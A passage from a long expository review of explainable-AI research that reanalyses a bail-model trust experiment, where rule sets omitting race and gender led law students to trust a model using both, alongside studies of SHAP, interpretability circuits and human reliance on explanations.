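The loan result follows from arithmetic, because a linear model's interventional credit for a feature is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the score falls when the feature moves to the average. The experiment still illustrates the difference in purpose. A rejected applicant wants to know what would change the score from this lender's model, while a biologist wants to know which genes matter and doesn't care which of several correlated genes one model happened to use. Someone who asks whether a court's model uses race is, like the applicant, asking about one particular model, so the test should alter the inputs directly.

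Unrealistic cases can distort answers about the model too. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, simulated cases with 20 features that normally all lie near the same value. In the outliers, five features lay near the opposite value. A detector identified every outlier, so those five features were the right explanation for its classifications. Interventional SHAP failed to rank them as the top five for a quarter of the outliers with little noise, and for two-thirds with more noise, because it mixed features from different cases and so created new outliers. A one-feature test replaces a single value, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

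For the bail model, how serious the problem is depends on which feature is changed. Changing James's race gives a realistic case, because a white defendant with his age, charge and housing is an ordinary person. Giving a tenant a house without removing the rent gives an unrealistic case if everyone in the records either owns a house or pays rent, but not both. A tester can report the results separately for altered cases that resemble real defendants and for those that don't. The test depends entirely on Janzing and colleagues' reply only in the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, where every case that separates the two rules is unrealistic.

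### When both explanations give the same decisions

If two rules give every real person the same label, it may not matter which one the model follows. Frye and colleagues make the best case for this view. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but the interventional credit for sex fell to zero. They argue that this result hides a bias, because two models that make the same predictions are equally biased, whether they use sex directly or infer it from other features. The observational credit for sex was similar in both networks.

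They are right about effects on groups. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model rejects women more often than men should compare the two groups' rejection rates, and the answer doesn't depend on which input causes the rejections.

But the model's decisions match only as long as the population stays the same. Lakkaraju and colleagues cite a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma are unlikely to die, a pattern that came from hospital records in which such patients had received more intensive care. A model that relied on asthma and one that relied on intensive care could make the same predictions for years, then differ when a hospital changed whom it treated intensively. A hospital that knew which feature its model used could anticipate the problem.

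People also change their own features in response to an explanation. Suppose a lender's model uses income, but an explanation of the model uses home ownership, which predicts income well. If an applicant borrows from relatives to buy a home, they will meet the explanation's condition for approval, but the model will still reject them because their income hasn't changed.

Finally, a law or policy may concern which inputs a model uses. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse a loan. A reason that names a feature the model ignores is false, even if a model that used the feature would have refused the same people. Similarly, two models can make identical decisions even though only one breaks a rule against using race. Such a rule achieves little if race can be inferred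 from the permitted features, so Frye and colleagues' argument has some merit here too.

The objection therefore holds for forecasts and for comparisons of outcomes between groups, provided that the population stays the same and nobody acts on the explanation. It also requires the decisions to be identical, not just similar. In the census experiment, 1.5% of people got a different prediction, and they could be the people whose predictions depended on sex.

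### Li's theorem about shifting populations

Li proves that a simplified explanation with a small average error can fail badly in a different population. The theorem compares an explanation with the true model and makes two assumptions:

- In the current population, their average losses differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$.
- There is a group $A$, with a positive share of the current population, in which the explanation's average loss is higher by at least $\delta$.

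Now replace a share $\lambda$ of the population with additional people from $A$. In the new population, the explanation's average loss exceeds the true model's by at least

$$\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

In the proof, the new people from $A$ add at least $\lambda\delta$ to the difference, and the remaining people can reduce it by at most $\varepsilon_0$. The true model's loss changes by at most $\lambda$ times the largest possible loss.

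The theorem applies to the 98.2% bail rules if we count the bail model's output as the right answer. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.018, $A$ contains the defendants for whom the rules and the model disagree, and $\delta$ is 1. If people like them replace 10% of the population, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 8.2%. The actual error would be 11.6%, which is 10% plus nine-tenths of the original 1.8%.

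Li concludes that no single simplified explanation stays valid everywhere, and recommends a set of explanations instead. But the theorem shows only that a harmful shift exists, not that one is likely. Each explanation in a set would also fail under some shift, though combining several might help if they fail on different people. Li also assumes that a simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere, which is not always true, because a model may contain redundant rules that an explanation can drop without changing any output.

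The theorem doesn't apply to the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, because the explanation makes no errors on the current population and the group $A$ doesn't exist. Increasing the share of some existing cases would never reveal the error, and only a new kind of case would. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one rival explanation over another, since an explanation that uses exactly the right features fails in the same way if its thresholds are slightly off.

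### Tests on models with different explanations

In June 2026, one-feature tests gave a discouraging result on whether differences between explanations reflect anything real. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) used *metamorphic testing*, which checks software by comparing its outputs with each other when nobody knows the correct output.

Researchers trained 85 models to predict California house prices and 85 to predict the quality scores of red wines. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then explained these models' predictions with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behavior around a single case.

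If two models have different top features, each should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. Spieker and colleagues tested this by shifting one feature at a time in 50 cases from each dataset.

| Data and method | Pairs with different top features | Of these, pairs with the expected difference in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Houses, SHAP | 10% | 24% |
| Houses, LIME | 3% | 28% |
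| Wine, SHAP | 12% | 34% |
| Wine, LIME | under 1% | too few to measure |

A pair passes only if both of its comparisons come out right. If each were a coin toss, 25% of pairs would pass, so these results are close to chance. Spieker and colleagues suggest that many of the differences come from the explanation method rather than the models. SHAP and LIME did better on an easier test, where their top-ranked feature moved the prediction more than their bottom-ranked one in 94% of cases for houses and 74–80% for wine.

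These comparisons involve several models, each with its own explanation, whereas the bail rule sets all explain one model, and nobody knows whether their differences would do as badly. A tester could easily apply the method to them by changing a feature that only one rule set uses and checking whether the model's output changes. Spieker and colleagues also warn that their shifts may have created unrealistic cases and that the results depend on the size of the shift.

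### Whether opening the model settles the matter

Models that people can read do not need such tests, so Rudin recommends using them from the start. Rudin expects them to lose little accuracy in many applications, because where many models predict about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

That same abundance means a court has to choose among readable models. If one of the two rule lists that Mata and colleagues printed gives a person "Yes" and the other gives "No", that person can reasonably ask why the court chose the list it did, and the court can give its reasons. But when explanations of a secret model conflict, the question is which one is true, and the court can't settle that by choosing one.

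Even full access to a neural network doesn't make it readable. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the steps a network carries out by studying its internal activity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the results are unique. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible part of the network on its own. They found 85 parts, or *circuits*, that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates such as AND and OR.

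This search compared outputs, much as fidelity does, so it might be expected to find many matches. But a stricter method gave a similar result. It started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing the internal activity had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues caution that large language models may behave differently from toy networks. They also leave open whether uniqueness matters, since any explanation that lets an engineer predict and control a network may be good enough for that purpose, though not for understanding the network.

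Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar pattern in small language models. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The correct answer is Scar. When Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity on the simpler question of who the main character is, the model answered "Simba". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and did the same for other two-step questions in three models.

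The full group of neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. These 17 included 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its answer, but only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. The study is small, and Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper that Yavuz cites, also found structurally different but faithful circuits for the same task in large language models.

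Tests that change activity inside a network can also mislead when they use unrealistic values. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, but replacing their activity with values from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons' activity hardly varied between questions, so zero was far outside its normal range. The 27% drop was therefore not evidence that the neurons stored anything about the particular city.

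Uncertainty about a network's internal steps doesn't affect tests that change one input at a time. All 85 circuits in the XOR network give the same output for each pair of inputs, so changing one input has the same effect in all of them.

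## The bail experiment on displayed features and trust

People who have only an explanation, and can't test it by running the model on altered cases, must judge the model by the features the explanation displays. Lakkaraju and Bastani studied how people do this by showing law students either the bail model or one of three faithful rule sets for it, and asking whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The underlying model was always the same, but almost everyone who saw race and gender in the rules said no, and most of those who didn't see them said yes.

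### The survey

All 47 participants were law students. Sixteen said they knew the bail process in depth, and the other 31 said they were at least somewhat familiar with it. There were 27 men and 20 women, and 5 of the 47 were African American.

The data described about 32,000 defendants in several US state courts from 1990 to 2009, using 37 features that included race, gender, housing, the current charge and the criminal record. In the MUSE experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues had used data on about 86,000 defendants from US courts in the same years to predict whether the court released them. The trust study used only defendants whom a court had released, presumably because its label "risky" means the person fled or committed a new crime while on bail.

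Before the experiment, each participant marked which of the 37 features a risk prediction should use and which it should leave out. Participants most often chose to leave out race and gender, and to use earlier jail terms and earlier missed court dates. In each list, the top two features got far more votes than any others, so race and gender became the prohibited features, and jail terms and missed court dates became the desired features.

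Because of the survey, the researchers didn't have to guess what the participants would object to. But the same people judged the rules after saying that a model should leave out race and gender. The survey may have prompted them to look for those two features and to answer consistently with what they had said earlier. People who hadn't taken the survey might react less strongly.

### The model and the rule sets

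Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the model to be one these participants would reject. It uses race and gender, and it ignores jail terms and missed court dates. It was right about 83.28% of the defendants in the test sample. The paper doesn't give the share of defendants who were risky, so readers can't tell whether the model is more accurate than calling everyone "not risky".

The model is a short decision set that anyone can read. It was a black box only to participants who saw an explanation instead of the model itself. Using a readable model was sensible because one group had to see how the model really worked, and nobody could have shown them the workings of a large neural network in a form they could judge.

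The three explanations differed in which of the four features they contained:

- **97.3% fidelity (E1 in the paper):** none of the four.
- **98.9% fidelity (E2):** all four.
- **98.2% fidelity (E3):** jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender. This is the set that is wrong about James and Robert.

Forty-one of the 47 students took part in the main experiment. Each was randomly assigned to see either one of the three explanations or the model itself, along with its fidelity (100% for the model). The researchers told everyone beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal, and set no time limit. They introduced the rules as an explanation of a black box designed to help judges with bail decisions, then asked, "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" Participants answered yes or no and wrote down their reasons.

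### The results

| | Jail terms and missed court dates not shown | Jail terms and missed court dates shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Race and gender shown** | The model itself: 9.1% trusted it (1 of 11) | 98.9% set: 10% (1 of 10) |
| **Race and gender not shown** | 97.3% set: 70% (7 of 10) | 98.2% set: 88% (8 of 9) |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report only percentages, so the counts in the table are reconstructed. The smallest groups that fit are 1 of 11 for 9.1%, 7 of 10 for 70% and 1 of 10 for 10%. The 88% could be 7 of 8 or 8 of 9. The paper also states that participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the 98.2% set as after seeing the model itself, which fits 8 of 9, since 7 of 8 would give 9.6. The four groups total 40 people, one fewer than the paper reports. No division of 41 people into four groups produces all four percentages, so perhaps one participant didn't answer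 the question.

In total, 2 of the 21 people who saw race and gender trusted the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who didn't see them. Differences in fidelity can't explain this, because people trusted the model least when they saw the two displays with the highest fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani say the participants' written reasons were also mainly about whether race and gender appeared, but they don't quote or count those reasons.

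### How strong the evidence is

With groups this small, a few unusual people could produce a large difference by chance. Fisher's exact test measures this risk by counting. Twenty people saw either the model or the 98.2% set, and nine of them said yes. If the display made no difference, any nine of the 20 were equally likely to be the ones who said yes, and there are 167,960 ways to choose nine people from 20. In 99 of these, eight come from the group that saw the 98.2% set and one from the group that saw the model, as in the experiment. In another 56, all nine come from the same group, which is an even less likely split. The probability of a result at least this unlikely is therefore

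$$p = \frac{99 + 56}{167{,}960} \approx 0.0009$$

Chance alone would rarely produce such a result. If the missing participant had belonged to one of these two groups and gone against the pattern, $p$ would still be about 0.002. Comparing those who saw race and gender with those who didn't, across all 40 people, gives a $p$ of about 0.00001.

The *size* of the effect is much less certain. Only one of the 11 people who saw the model trusted it, and if two had, the ratio would have been 4.9 instead of 9.8. A standard 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 64. The difference of 80 percentage points is more certain, with an interval from roughly 37 to 92, so the effect is large even at the low end.

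Lakkaraju and Bastani also suggest that showing the desired features raised trust further, from 70% to 88%, but the data don't establish this. Fisher's test gives a $p$ of about 0.58 for the difference between the two groups, so chance alone would produce a gap this large more often than not. If one person in each group had answered differently, the order would have reversed, with 78% for the 98.2% set and 80% for the 97.3% set. Desired features may still matter, since the interval for their effect runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 51. Reliably detecting a true difference between 70% and 89% would take roughly 70 people in each group.

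The desired features also made no visible difference when race and gender were displayed. Only one person in each of those groups trusted the model, so the experiment could hardly have detected a further loss of trust.

### The prediction about acceptable explanations

The theorems about misleading explanations assume that users trust a model if its explanation is faithful enough and acceptable, meaning that it includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani write that the experiment shows this assumption is a good estimate of users' decisions.

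The prediction held for three of the four groups. The 97.3% set omits jail terms and missed court dates, so people who saw it were not expected to trust the model, but 7 of 10 did. The prediction matches the answers of 30 of the 40 participants. A simpler rule, that people trust the model unless they see race or gender, matches 34, but it was fitted after the fact and needs a new test. Still, the result for the 97.3% set is clear enough to suggest that people don't need to see the desired features to trust the model.

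If the simpler prediction is right, misleading explanations are easier to produce than the theorems assume. A rule set could mislead by leaving out race and gender while remaining faithful, without also including features that the model may not use.

The experiment didn't test how fidelity affects trust. All four displays had a fidelity above 97%, so nobody saw a rule set without race that matched the model on only, say, 80% of defendants. The results therefore don't show how much mismatch would have worried participants, or whether they paid any attention to the fidelity figure.

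### The follow-up with several explanations

The six students who were not in the main experiment took part in a follow-up, in which they could use MUSE to explore different explanations of the same bail model. For instance, a judge could ask how the model treats defendants of different races, and MUSE would put race in the outer conditions. One of the six (16.7%) said they would trust the model.

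Lakkaraju and Bastani point out that this is close to the 9.1% for people who saw the model itself, and they suggest interactive exploration as a way to protect users from misleading explanations. With six people, the 95% interval for the trust rate runs from about 0.4% to 64%. The difference from the 98.2% set is harder to attribute to chance, since comparing 1 of 6 with 8 of 9 gives a $p$ of about 0.01. But that comparison is less reliable than those within the main experiment, because the paper doesn't say how the researchers picked the six.

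The follow-up also changed two things at once by letting participants see several explanations and letting them see race and gender. The paper doesn't report which explanations they called up, but all six had taken the survey, so they had good reason to ask about race. If they did, they probably distrusted the model for the same reason as the people who saw the 98.9% set, and a single explanation that mentioned race might have reduced their trust as much. To test whether seeing several explanations has its own effect, researchers would need a group that could explore many rule sets, none of which mentioned race or gender.

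Exploration works as a safeguard only if the user asks the right question. It could also backfire, because rules grouped by race mention race even if the model ignores it. A judge who rejects any rules that mention race would wrongly reject that model.

### What the design leaves open

The experiment included only one model, which does use race and gender. Participants who saw its workings refused to trust it, and so did those who saw the 98.9% set. But the experiment can't show whether people shown that set would have recognized an acceptable model. Testing this would require a model that ignores race, explained by faithful rules that mention it. People who react to the word "race" would reject that model too.

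Race and gender also always appeared together, so it is unknown whether either alone would have been enough. The displays differed in more than the four features. The model has six rules with ten conditions inside its two groups of defendants, while the 98.2% set has eight rules with 21 conditions inside three groups. Greater length can itself be persuasive. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports an experiment in which people trusted a discriminatory model more when its explanation contained extra details that were accurate but irrelevant. But length is unlikely to explain the main result in the bail study unless the 98.9% set was much shorter than the 98.2% set. The bail paper doesn't print the 98.9% set, so readers can't check its length.

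Participants may have disliked the model's rules for other reasons. The rules label a Black man risky for not paying rent and do not use his criminal record. A participant could think this a foolish way to predict flight, whether or not they objected to using race.

Using students is a more serious limitation if the results are meant to apply to judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, ran the same legal reasoning experiment with 31 US federal judges and 91 elite US law students. The judges' decisions were strongly related to a factor that aroused sympathy and not to the law, while the students followed the law and not their sympathies. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, plausibly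 generalize to what judges do. Judges might therefore care less than students about whether a model uses a prohibited feature, but this is a guess, since neither work is about trust in a predictive model.

Judges don't necessarily use an explanation as its designers intend, either. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, showed eight sitting state judges how the recommendation of a real pretrial risk tool would change if one fact about a defendant were different. At first the judges thought the facts had really changed. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because they felt they had to decide about the actual defendant. These one-feature changes can reveal what a model depends on, but even after coaching, the judges didn't use them to evaluate the tool. However, the judges were deciding individual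 cases, while the law students had to say whether a court should use a model at all, which is more often a question for administrators and lawmakers.

Finally, the students risked nothing by saying they would trust the model. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish *perceived* trust, which people report, from *demonstrated* trust, which shows in their behavior. The bail study measured only perceived trust, with one yes-or-no answer per person. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, stated trust in the system correlated at 0.425 with following its recommendations, which means it accounted for about 18% of the variation. Within the groups for which the paper gives figures, the correlation was negative. A law student who says in a survey that they would trust the bail model might hesitate to release or jail anyone on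 its advice, or might follow it without thinking.

### Bad reasoning or a false assumption

Fifteen of the 19 people who saw rules that didn't mention race or gender were ready to deploy a model that uses both. They may have made a reasoning error, treating a summary of the model's outputs as a list of everything the model uses. Or they may have reasoned soundly from the false assumption that an honest summary of a bail model would mention race if the model used it.

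The assumption is natural. If a colleague summarizes a contract without mentioning a penalty clause, most people will conclude there isn't one, because the colleague would know they'd want to hear about it. Participants had told the researchers that they most wanted a model to leave out race and gender. Nobody told them that the researchers had then prevented two of the rule sets from using race and gender in their conditions.

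Experience with real bail tools would support the same assumption. The Public Safety Assessment, which the eight judges used, calculates its scores from nine factors, and APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists them all. They include earlier failures to appear in court and earlier sentences to incarceration, but not race or gender. Because the list is complete, a reader who concludes that the scores don't use race is right. The 98.2% set looks much like that list, so a student who knew such tools could easily assume that its rules were complete too.

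A small calculation shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose a student initially thinks that half of all bail models use race. The student also believes that a summary will mention race for 90% of the models that use it and for 10% of those that don't. After reading a summary without race, the student should estimate the chance that the model uses race as

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 10\%$$

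If the people who made the summary always leave race out, whatever the model does, its absence carries no information and the chance stays at 50%. Both answers come from the same reasoning and differ only because of the belief about how the summary was made.

There is also evidence that participants reasoned badly. The warning that the explanations were only correlational should have made them doubt that the rules displayed everything the model used. But the warning was abstract, and a student could have taken it to mean that missed court dates don't cause crime, which is a point about defendants, not the model. Since everyone got the warning, the experiment can't show whether it had any effect. The paper also doesn't mention telling participants how accurate the model was. If they didn't know, those willing to deploy it were hasty even assuming it ignored race, because a model with a faithful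 explanation can still be inaccurate.

People also read too much into explanations when nobody has removed anything from them. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 people four kinds of accurate explanation of simple medical models. Some of the questions couldn't be answered from the explanation, and participants could choose "cannot infer from the explanation". For example, a feature-importance chart doesn't show whether more insulin raises or lowers the predicted risk. Participants recognized such gaps at most 39% of the time for any kind of explanation, and those who missed them were more confident than those who noticed. Four out of five participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and the questions weren't about features missing from a set of rules. Still, the results make it likely that some of the law students would have read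 too much into the rules even if they had known how the researchers made them.

A further experiment could test the two accounts by showing the 98.2% set to two groups and telling only one of them that the researchers had removed race and gender from the rules. If trust fell sharply in the informed group, the false assumption would explain most of the original result. If it stayed near 88%, the problem would be how people reason from the rules, and telling people how an explanation was built would do little to protect them.

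## Other studies of trust, with one explanation and with several

In the bail experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani asked each law student a single yes-or-no question about one model. Other researchers have run larger experiments that vary which features an explanation displays, how well it fits the model, or whether people also see a rival explanation. Most of these experiments explain single decisions rather than giving rules for a whole model, and none repeats the bail study directly. But several record both whether people follow a model's advice and what they say about the model, and the two often disagree.

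### Stated trust, reliance and well-placed trust

*Stated trust* is how much people tell a researcher they trust the model. *Reliance* is how often they follow the model's advice. Their trust is *well placed* if they follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

Suppose a model advises three people on the same 20 yes-or-no cases and is right about 12 of them:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Reliance | Correct decisions |
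|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 60% |
| Ben | 10 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 60% | 80% |
| Cara | 7 of 12 | 5 of 8 | 60% | 50% |

Ben and Cara rely on the model equally, but only Ben can tell its good advice from its bad advice. An explanation that made Ana behave like Cara would reduce her reliance on the model and make her decisions worse.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a related measure, *false trust*, which is the share of wrong answers among those a person accepts as correct. It is 40% for Ana, 17% for Ben and 42% for Cara.

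How much trust people report doesn't reliably separate people like Ben from people like Cara. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied people who made decisions with an AI system and its explanations. Those who reported more trust agreed with the system more often, so they rejected good advice less often but accepted bad advice more often, and these effects cancelled out.

### Displayed features when the advice stays the same

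The study closest to a large replication of the bail result used a task with lower stakes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw an AI recommendation for each biography and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. A third of participants saw only the recommendation. The others also saw the words that LIME had identified as most important to it, which were words about the job for one group, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and words that predict gender for the other, such as "husband", "wife" and pronouns.

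The highlights came from two different models, but both gave the same recommendations for all 14 biographies, so the groups differed only in which features they were shown. Eight of the recommendations were right and six were wrong. Every error followed a stereotype by calling a female professor a teacher or a male teacher a professor.

People who saw job words rated the fairness of the AI's procedures 3.53 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and people who saw gendered words rated it 2.54. This is a large difference, slightly more than one standard deviation. Their behavior differed much less. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the study, reports that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation, which is about 0.6 more overrides per person over 14 biographies.

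People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode more of the wrong recommendations, but also more of the right ones, and the ratio between the two did not improve. Accuracy was 59% without highlights, 57% with job words highlighted and 58% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for people who gave the highest. If the relationship is roughly linear, each one-point drop in the rating goes with about five percentage points more overriding. The one-point gap in ratings between the groups would then predict a difference close to the 4.5 points observed. This fits the idea that people override a model because they think it is unfair. But participants rated the model's fairness after the task, so some may have rated it low because they had often disagreed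 with it.

The overrides did change how errors were split between women and men. Without highlights, participants labeled 41.3% of the female professors as teachers but only 21.9% of the male ones. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from about 19 points to 9.7, while highlighting job-related words widened it. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that participants had only shifted errors from one group to the other without catching more of them.

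This result supports the main finding of the bail study, with far more participants and without a survey beforehand to remind them which features they objected to. However, the highlights came from models that actually used those words, so people who rated the gendered model as less fair were right about its inputs, whereas the 98.2% bail rules gave readers a false impression of the inputs.

### Gender and a proxy for gender

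An explanation can also show a proxy, as the bail rules without race may have done. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice proxies. They asked 350 participants in the US to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. Each participant saw ten applicants with a model's predictions, then answered a survey, and later judged ten more.

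The researchers took real loan records and assigned each applicant a made-up gender, so that women repaid late more often than men. They trained models that used either gender or the applicant's university, where a women's college served as a proxy for gender. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

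The table shows how the charts changed people's answers in the first round, compared with people who saw the same kind of applicants and predictions without charts:

| Measure | Chart includes gender | Chart includes university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness across genders, from 1 to 5 | −0.89 | No significant change |
| Share of women predicted to repay on time | −13 points | −7 points |
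| Women's rate divided by men's rate | −0.13 | −0.10 |

People noticed the unfairness when gender was in the chart, but not when the chart showed a women's college counting against an applicant. Some took this as information about the college's quality, and one wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

The university result suggests that people would also fail to recognize a proxy in a set of bail rules, at least if the connection is no more obvious than the one between a college's name and gender. It doesn't show that people would be misled about a model's inputs, because the model in that study did use the university.

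It is harder to explain why people who saw the gender charts thought the model was less fair to women and yet became more likely to predict that women would repay late. In the biography experiment, gendered words led people to override the model more often. One reason for the difference may be that the loan charts included other features, such as the size of the loan and the applicant's job, so a participant who disliked the use of gender could still find a reason to agree with the model. With the biographies, people saw only the gendered words as the model's reasons. The charts also correctly showed that women repaid late more often in the artificial data, and agreeing with the model raised accuracy by about four percentage points. One participant accepted a prediction because "according to AI, male gender is more likely to complete loan".

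The gender charts hardly changed stated trust. Of six statements about trust, they significantly affected only one, lowering agreement that the system "works well". Estimates for confidence in the system and for how it compares with an untrained person were also negative, but too imprecise to establish a loss of trust. A model can therefore look unfair without looking much less competent. The bail question, whether someone would trust the model "enough to deploy it", combines judgments of fairness and competence, which could partly explain why race and gender had such a large effect there. The loan survey also included a question closer to the bail question, whether participants would like to use the system if they were loan officers, but the reported trust results don't include that item.

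Before the second round, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some participants in the university groups also learned how strongly each college was associated with gender. Among people with charts, learning both facts lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 points and raised the ratio of women's to men's approvals by 0.16. Among people without charts, the same facts lowered the fairness rating by 0.42 but did not significantly change the ratio.

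Part of the gain from adding disclosures to the explanation charts only repaired harm that the charts had done. When Goyal and colleagues compared people who had both with people who had neither, they found no significant difference in the ratio. Disclosure also failed with some participants, one of whom wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested charts of a model's supposed ethnic bias. Each of 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart. With the charts, their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone, but only marginally fairer than with recommendations alone. The researchers had balanced the recommendations across groups and used a random number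 generator to set the bias that each chart displayed. The study therefore measures how people respond to a warning about bias, and can't show whether such charts help them tell a biased model from an unbiased one.

### Whether people notice low fidelity

The bail experiment didn't test whether a poor fit would reduce trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied both how well the explanation fit the model and how accurate the model was. Their participants, 286 after exclusions, labeled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive, then labeled the same tweets again while seeing a model's answers.

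The models classified 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets correctly; the researchers had trained the 3% model on reversed labels. For each model, some people saw highlights on the four words in each tweet that mattered most to the model's answer, others saw about four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. To check fidelity, the researchers gave each model only the highlighted words and counted how often its answer stayed the same. In the sets of tweets that participants saw, the answer stayed the same for 97–100% of tweets with the important words and 64–74% with random ones, compared with about 50% expected from a coin toss.

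Afterwards, participants answered 19 questions about trust. The average scores were:

| Model's accuracy | Important words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Highlighting random words reduced trust in the 76% model, but highlighting the important words did not. Both kinds of highlight reduced trust in the 97% model by about the same amount. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people found even the important words unconvincing, because a model can rely on statistical patterns that make little sense to a reader.

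The experiment also measured how often people dropped a correct answer to follow the model when it was wrong. For the 97% model, they did so 36% of the time with the important words highlighted, 17% with random words highlighted and 6% with no highlights. People who saw the important words highlighted reported less trust than people who saw no highlights, but followed the model's mistakes far more often. These percentages are uncertain because each group had about 32 people, and the model was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to follow a mistake.

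People seem even less sensitive to bad explanations of images. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas report an experiment in which 1,058 people guessed the ages of faces in photographs. Most of them saw a model's estimate before guessing, and some also saw one of three kinds of map showing which parts of the photograph supposedly mattered to the model. Good maps came from the model itself and focused on areas such as the eyes and mouth. Misleading maps came from another model, which had learned to use the background. Random maps highlighted patches near the edge of the photograph. All the estimates came from the same model.

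Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a person's guess and the model's estimate, so their measure is one of reliance. None of the maps changed this distance significantly. Guesses were off by an average of 10.0 years without the model, 8.4 with its estimate alone, and 8.0, 8.5 and 8.7 with the good, misleading and random maps. People rated how clear and reasonable the explanations were, giving the good maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71, so even maps of the background got a favorable rating. One participant noticed that the model had located the face poorly, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

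Bad maps may still have an effect. The confidence interval includes the possibility that random maps moved people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the model's, which would be a substantial loss of reliance. People could also judge the model's estimate by looking at the face, so they needed the map less than a law student needs the rules for a hidden bail model.

The unfaithful explanations in both experiments, random words and patches of wall, also looked implausible, so a person who rejects them may be reacting only to how they look. Papenmeier and colleagues say that researchers still need to test explanations that look sensible but don't match the model. The 98.2% bail rules are closer to that kind of explanation.

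Users of a rule set could in principle detect its errors by comparing its labels with the model's. At a fidelity of 98.2%, a judge who compared them for 50 typical defendants would expect about one mismatch and have a 40% chance of finding none ($0.982^{50} \approx 0.40$). Even after finding a mismatch, the judge would know only that the rules had failed for that person, not that the model used race.

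### When a second model disagrees

Conflicting explanations are a practical problem for people who build models. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of data scientists by Krishna and colleagues, which found that explanations disagree about which features matter, and disagree more for complex models. But researchers have to vary the conflict in an experiment to learn how it affects trust.

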